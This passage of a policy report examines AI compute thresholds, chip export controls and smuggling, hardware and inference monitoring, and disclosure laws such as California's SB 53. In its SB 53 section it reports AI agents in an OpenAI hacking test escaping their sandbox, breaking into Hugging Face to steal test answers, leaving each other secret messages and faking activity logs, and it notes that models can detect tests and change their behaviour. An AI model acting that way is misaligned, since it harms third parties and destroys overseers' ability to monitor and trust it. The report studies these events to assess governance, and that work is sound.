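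### Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵

McCandlish says Anthropic called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

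David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, so the rule would cover less capable systems and impose costs that small firms would struggle to absorb (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Four days later, Kaplan undercut the first part of this argument by disclosing that some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

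The worry about small firms is more justified. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A legislature can exempt start-ups by adding a revenue or spending test, as California did for its heavier duties, but the exemption would also cover a start-up with a dangerous model.

A lower threshold also gives regulators more models to deal with. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assuming that compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 40% of it, later 30%, to train models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

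| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

In April 2025, only about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶. The forecast of 165 models comes from a database of notable models, so it probably misses some obscure ones, but it also includes models that the American and European rules might not cover. It could be too high if other developers follow Anthropic in getting frontier results from smaller training runs. A regulator could probably handle 165 notifications, but testing 165 models thoroughly would take a large staff.

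### A threshold that follows the frontier

Another approach, shown in the last row of the table, is to cover every model whose training compute is within some distance of the largest training run so far. The number of covered models stays manageable, and nobody has to keep amending the law. Cohere's primer also suggested dynamic thresholds.

A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, while the compute needed for any particular capability falls. If the largest run grew from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of it would rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A model that needed review one year could be exempt the next, even though it was just as useful to someone planning an attack. That might be acceptable if defences had improved, as they may in cybersecurity, where defenders get better models too, but it would be harder to justify for biological weapons.

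Relative thresholds are also hard to apply in practice, because a developer can't tell whether one will cover its next model without knowing the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they usually keep secret. Under California's law, officials who review its definitions should favour ones that developers can apply before training, that are simple and that outsiders can verify, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A fixed FLOP count is simple, easy to apply before training and fairly easy for outsiders to verify, which helps explain why legislators keep using it.

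### Testing models and covering companies

Capability tests measure something much closer to danger than training compute does, but they do worse on California's criteria because they can't be run until a model has been trained. Different ways of testing can also give different results, and good tests are getting harder to design. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that models become too capable for existing tests. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older benchmark, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, as mostly saturated.

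Kaplan would combine evidence about what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI is doing. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This would be a much better guide than any single number, but it needs skilled outside examiners, who are in short supply. A compute threshold could still help them decide where to look first.

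Company-level tests avoid the need to rank models. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead applies to organisations that spent at least $100 million over the past year and put $5 million or more into a single model. Better algorithms are unlikely to take a leading company out of scope, because it can spend whatever it saves on more research. The weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit in their own proposal, is that small groups may eventually be able to build dangerous models cheaply. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes further, announcing recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow.

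Compute still matters a great deal to research, which strengthens the case for company-level tests. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though Kaplan also argues that the size of a single training run has become a poor guide. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, but finding those algorithms requires experiments that use compute. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train may depend on years of experiments that only a company with vast data centres could have run.

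It is still unclear how strictly AI research progress depends on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without a compute shortage holding it back. He thinks a shortage could still slow research later. If it does, a company's total compute for the year would be a better warning sign than the compute used to train any one of its models. Anthropic's disclosure would then be a reason to count compute by company.

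### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would be each frontier model's total training compute and its results on tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies could report these to a regulator in confidence, with separate compute figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The regulator could then judge a compute threshold by how many dangerous models and how many harmless ones exceed it. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be a good filter if nine in ten of the models that failed a weapons test were above it, but a bad one if half were below.

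Developers could measure erosion directly by reporting each year the smallest training run that reproduces a capability from an older model. Separate figures for hacking, biology and AI research would show whether the sixfold average hides large differences between them. Davidson also wants companies to publish data on how they measure algorithmic progress, which would help show how much of it depends on scale. The figure missing from the dispute over OpenAI's loss curve is how much compute went into each of the 13 models.

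## Can compute limits be enforced, and do they reach models in use?

A limit on compute has to hold against people who will pay to get round it, whereas a compute threshold only has to pick out models for testing. The longest trial of such a limit is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. It is meant to protect national security more than to make AI systems safe, but a government restricting compute for safety would face the same problems. It would have to know where the chips are and what people do with them, and the restriction would have to affect the models people use.

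### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The controls have tightened and loosened several times. The Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for Chinese customers, the H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the department required a licence for it in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 the United States began allowing sales of the more powerful H200. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026.

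Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, although American-owned buyers are mostly exempt.

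The rule sets "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s at one data centre or a linked group. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, those chips would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slow for training a frontier model. But if one copy of a finished model needs a few dozen chips, they could run around 20 copies, and each copy can serve many people. The bureau says it wants to limit both training and running advanced models, but the threshold restricts training much more than running.

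The same rule formally repeals a Biden-era scheme that included an export category for model weights, the parameters of a trained model. The government never enforced the scheme.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, out of China for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

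### How many chips get through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed computers "are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

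Senators wanted to know how many chips had gone missing, but according to McGuire, Huang could not or would not tell them. His testimony therefore establishes that smuggling happens but provides little information about its scale.

The most careful public estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that chips with the combined computing speed of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, making up roughly a third of all the compute in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

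Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of the diverted compute has been detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resulting median is about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and gives about 700,000.

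The agreement between the two offers limited reassurance, because both depend on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips. About nine-tenths of the alleged diversion also comes from just two cases, an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and the allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies smuggling. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of its chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If that is right, the alleged total falls by about 40%. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

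Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone, or 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on this work.

Trade statistics are a better cross-check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia alone. This makes the low end of Epoch AI's range harder to believe, although discrepancies in trade data can have innocent causes.

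The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, where they say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100s at the power draw of an H100 cluster, though the figure is nearly a year more recent than Epoch AI's.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and much of this renting was legal before the November rule. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and these rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

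### What people pay to get round the controls

Under the third test in the opening section, paying to get around a limit is evidence that the limit binds. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. At double the price, a fixed budget buys half as many chips, so for buyers of smuggled chips the controls work more like a heavy tax than a ban.

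The markup also comes close to the first test, which compares what barred and permitted buyers pay for the same chip. Part of the markup covers the smuggler's costs and risk, so it is an imperfect measure of the shadow price. But nobody would pay it if the legal alternatives were just as good.

There is also some evidence on the second test, which is whether behaviour changes when the limit does. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while the United States was restricting the H20. When Washington lifted the restriction, grey-market demand seemed to fall. Beijing's own import limits then made the evidence harder to interpret, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H20 might have been blocked by its own government.

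The controls therefore limit China's supply of chips, but some restricted chips still get through. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, a perfectly enforced ban would have left China with about a third less compute at the end of 2025, not counting any that Chinese buyers would have obtained in other ways. All of this evidence shows how much Chinese companies want chips, but not whether the chips they failed to get would have run anything dangerous.

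### Checking where chips are and what they do

McGuire blames the leaks partly on the government's reliance on private companies to enforce its rules. Better technical checks would make that reliance less risky. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware and rates how ready each one is.

The simplest enforcement methods are customer checks like those banks make to prevent money laundering. A cloud provider confirms each customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the compute. Providers already keep detailed billing records, and software can use data such as power consumption and network traffic to tell AI training from other work. In one set of tests, the software was right 95% of the time, but the customers weren't trying to hide anything.

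Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, a tiny fraction of the chips' value.

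With metering, the chip itself would count the operations it performs, so an inspector could check a FLOP limit without relying on the developer's figures. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and nobody has built a version fit for enforcing a law.

Attestation means that a chip uses a secret key, built in at the factory, to sign a statement about the software it is running. A regulator could use this, for example, to confirm without seeing a developer's code that the developer had run a required safety test. Cloud companies already sell a limited form of attestation to reassure customers about security.

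| Check | What it would tell a regulator | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How much compute each customer uses | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Whether the declared chips are on site | Currently deployable |
| Customer checks | Who is behind a large order | Near-term |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
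| Attestation | What a chip is running | Near-term using commercial technology; a version that could withstand a hostile state requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | How much computation a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether a training run matched its description | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Whether every party agreed to a run | Speculative |

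"Near-term" means the check needs engineering work but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. More demanding checks get lower ratings. A national regulator dealing with companies that mostly obey the law could do a lot with the checks in the first few rows. A treaty between rivals needs metering and proof of training, because neither side would trust the other's claims, and Ansari finds these among the least mature.

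On-chip mechanisms may also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, governments could start relying on them between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari worries that China or others may have built rival chip factories by then, so a few governments could no longer dictate what goes into every chip. Until the mechanisms are ready, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have to rely on inspectors, paperwork and satellite images.

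Ansari also argues against waiting for tamper-proof chips. Nuclear inspectors make it likely that cheating will leave evidence, though they don't make cheating impossible. Governance hardware could meet the same standard much sooner than it could be made tamper-proof.

Location checks are the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that Congress may attach to its annual defence bill, would require them for exported AI chips. The committee text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method. Inspections alone might satisfy it. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives said privately that the company could implement them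 (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, Foster's account fits Ansari's rating better than the association's does.

A limit like SB 27's depends on what a company uses its chips for, so finding the chips would not be enough to enforce it. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing of the compute reallocation they propose could keep the error in a company's reported shares to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, such audits could verify a large cut but not a small one. A company reporting 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, which is still far below the 66% in their example of a company that isn't holding back. But if a law only required a cut from 66% to 60%, the company could report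 60% while still using 66%, and the audit might miss it.

### Copies, distillation and cheaper inference

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training doesn't stop people copying or running a finished model. Distillation also lets one developer gain part of the benefit of another's compute without copying its model. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique during talks in July.

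Nobody has shown how much distillation helps. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. By the fourth test in the opening section, a binding compute limit should favour developers who need less compute. The progress of companies that distil is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because distillation saves money even for companies that can buy all the chips they want.

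Running a model at a given level of ability is also quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some tasks, the cost falls much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

This rate can be used to estimate how long the effect of a cut in inference compute would last. If a government cut a company's inference compute to a tenth, and compute needs fell as fast as cost, the company could provide its original service again after about 11 months. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, which don't help a company that can't buy them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites figures showing hardware costs falling about 30% a year, and excluding that decline lengthens the delay to a little over a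 year. Prices also include profit margins, so this is only a rough guide. After the delay, the company would still be behind anyone using the newest models, but a model dangerous enough to worry about today would be back in full use.

### Governing the compute that runs models

One response is to regulate inference compute as well. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked American executive order don't cover it. This matters more now that models can improve their answers by working for longer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts or reason at length. A training threshold would miss the second model, but whoever supplied the chips could see its heavy use of compute at deployment.

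Inference rules are appealing because they act on deployment itself. Cloud companies can keep records of who runs a model at scale, check which model a customer is running, and cut the customer off. Regulators could then stop a system after release, which they can't do with limits on training. This approach would work best against uses that need a lot of compute, such as a service with millions of users or a large team of AI agents.

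Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference and found that a major provider already uses commercial technology for 15 of them. This is a better record than for hardware, but it depends on the cooperation of the company running the model. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a state running the model itself. Further training can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the hosting platform may survive. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but a second rater who scored seven agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

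Privacy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring inference than to monitoring training. Training involves a few very large jobs from a few companies, while monitoring inference could expose what millions of people ask. The law on that is less developed than the technology. Measuring only how much compute each customer uses would be less intrusive, but regulators couldn't distinguish a dangerous service from a popular one that way.

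### Can hardware rules reach open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the hardest case because users can run them without a cloud company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting their release, the usual proposal, could make things worse. Most countries can't train frontier models, so open weights are one of their main routes to AI they control. It predicts that if governments close that route without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move out of regulators' sight, to smuggled chips, informal channels and providers outside Western regulation.

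Its alternative is to let the weights spread and regulate the chips, since every copy of a model needs hardware to run on. Chips could record what they run and attest to it, and they could limit how much computing anyone does without attestation. An international body, loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee the system. Someone could then download a powerful model freely but would need to accept supervision to run it at scale.

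This is a good answer for large deployments, provided the chips exist. Ansari says most of the mechanisms it relies on still require R&D, and older chips wouldn't have them. The answer is much less convincing for small models. In February 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family included versions that people could run on their own machines, and tools for doing this are easy to find. Research cited in Ansari's hardware paper warns that a limit low enough to catch such models would also catch universities and ordinary businesses. Countries that import chips would also object, because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would control whether their computers worked.

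### Who is slowed, and for how long

Chinese frontier developers are the clearest example of actors slowed by compute limits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Chinese-designed chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) forecasts that strict controls, enforced against both smuggling and remote access, would raise total American compute in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times.

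A gap in compute can be roughly converted into a delay. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a sixth of another's compute reaches that capability a year later. Doubling the gap adds about five months, or about eight at the slower estimate of 2.8-fold a year. The calculation assumes that both developers know the same methods and use the same share of their total compute for their largest training runs.

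If the United States paused, the compute gap alone would suggest that the nearest Chinese company would need a year or more to catch up. The actual delay is probably shorter, and Scher and colleagues thought it would be only about six months. Distillation may explain some of the difference, and so may a decision to concentrate scarce chips on a few large runs.

The compute gap in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group estimates a gap of 5 to 17 times under strict controls, and 3 to 5 times under a looser policy that lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. Strict controls with fast growth in Chinese chipmaking would leave the same fivefold gap as loose controls with slow growth. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

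The leading American companies can buy the chips these controls deny to China. Only a domestic limit such as SB 27's would slow those companies, and the length of the delay would depend on numbers the bill leaves blank.

Compute limits cause almost no delay for small groups running downloaded models once the weights are public. A group that needs only a few dozen chips, or a good home computer, can start the same day. Limits on training or controls on the developer might still delay the model's release.

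## Does disclosure change what AI developers do?

Disclosure can keep an unsafe model out of use only if every step from publication to a changed decision works. California's SB 53 has applied to AI developers since January 2026. Since 2023, New York City has had a disclosure law for employers that use hiring software. Both laws have been in force long enough to give some evidence of which steps fail.

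### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the longest-running measure of what AI companies make public. It has 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Lowest and highest |
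|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 and 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 and 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 14 and 95 |

Some of the rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2023 the researchers looked for information companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and some disclosed information for the first time. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). They also changed some indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The drop, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls significant, doesn't mean that a typical company cut its disclosures by a third.

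In the 2025 scores, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, all scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses got around five times as many points as the other nine for information about how they built their models. Business customers may be asking for that information, which would fit the earlier argument that buyers can enforce disclosure when the risk is their own. But there are only four such companies, and one of them, IBM, scored 95.

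These scores predate SB 53, so they provide a baseline for judging the law's effect. They measure only how much companies publish, so a company could score 95 while releasing a dangerous model.

### SB 53's first year

The most visible product of SB 53 is the published safety framework. Most leading developers had already written one voluntarily, starting with Anthropic in 2023, so the existence of these documents is little evidence of the law's effect. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law in December 2025, but kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

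Incident reporting faced a serious test within seven months of its start. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to their test. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

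Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. California's reporting rule seems to have prompted neither disclosure. On 10 August an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how an incident could fall outside the law's reporting requirement. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm to someone. The fourth, for models that deceive their developers, applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They thought the requirement to show greater risk would be the hardest to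 meet. They also noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Late in August, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. This makes the case for deception much stronger, but the state had answered more than two weeks earlier. As Arnold and Llerena argue, incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require proof of deception before anyone has to file one. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary.

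Voluntary disclosure filled part of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since publicised other cases of agents acting without authorisation. But Reuters then linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. Nobody outside government can yet say how many reports the state has received, because its first anonymised annual summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

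European law has a similar gap. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. A model that escaped from a test and did little damage would probably fall outside that definition. The code of practice adds serious security breaches, but only for companies that sign it. Reports go to the EU's AI Office in confidence, so the public can't count them. The Act lets the European Commission share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn about an American company's accident from the Commission. Arnold and Llerena think this sharing could be useful to the United States.

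### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't. It also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

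OpenAI published its rule and its risk rating, which let an outsider compare them and spot a possible violation. But OpenAI had written the rule itself, and it then explained in the model's safety report what the rule had meant. A regulator would find it hard to fine a company for breaking an ambiguous promise.

California has pursued OpenAI harder over the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already building an AI oversight programme in February (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing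 and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of public nuisance and deceptive safety claims. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that the new law can be enforced effectively. But it shows one way publication can matter, because a prosecutor can call a safety claim deceptive only if the company made one. SB 53 makes companies put more of those claims in writing.

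Publicity also changed OpenAI's lobbying. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. The change is real, though a tougher law would also apply to OpenAI's competitors.

### Whether outsiders can judge what they read

METR's study of Anthropic is the best test so far of how well outsiders can assess a developer's account. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

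In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

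A company has a respectable reason to redact ways it has found to speed up AI research, since publishing them would help every other company speed up as well. Publishing them would also reduce Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell which concern led to any particular redaction.

The public can still examine the benchmark evidence. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. A sceptic could conclude from these figures that the acceleration was modest, and most of the evidence likely to change the sceptic's mind is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks,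 which matters a great deal for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

The abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview jumped well above the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as admitting that its most direct evidence for this was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

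Experts with access to a developer's private reports can judge its claims much better than the public can. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Both versions might be defensible, but only someone who had seen the private one could know how close the estimate was to two.

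METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

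This kind of scrutiny requires the company's permission, and the company sets the terms. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. A regulator would most want to know about OpenAI's organisational failures, but the result barely touched on them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local.

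Access may also become less useful as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works well when the obstacle is a trade secret, as with the simple statistical tools some American courts use in sentencing. It works less well for models that can detect tests and change their behaviour, because even a developer's honest report would then contain misleading results. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six governance arrangements, though agents that faked their own logs are a fairly concrete example of the problem.

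### When the danger is public and work continues

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The revised policy promised more disclosure, including regular public risk reports of the kind METR later reviewed.

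Outsiders learned immediately that Anthropic had weakened its promise, but the promise stayed weak. Anthropic released a series of more capable models that year. Its disclosures improved in some ways just as its commitment to stop became weaker, which is a problem for anyone who uses transparency as a measure of safety.

SB 53 could do little about this, because the Responsible Scaling Policy was a voluntary document and a company may rewrite even its official framework. The law may even discourage ambitious promises. A developer risks a fine if it breaks a promise to pause in its official framework, but almost nothing if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures". There is no evidence that avoiding fines was Anthropic's motive, and competition explains the decision well enough. But any company revising its framework will have an incentive to promise less.

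METR's findings in November are a second case. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which was meant to give early warning that AI was dramatically speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full evidence. Disclosure gave the public a serious warning, but readers could not stop anything themselves, and someone with more power would have to act.

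### When companies hold a model back

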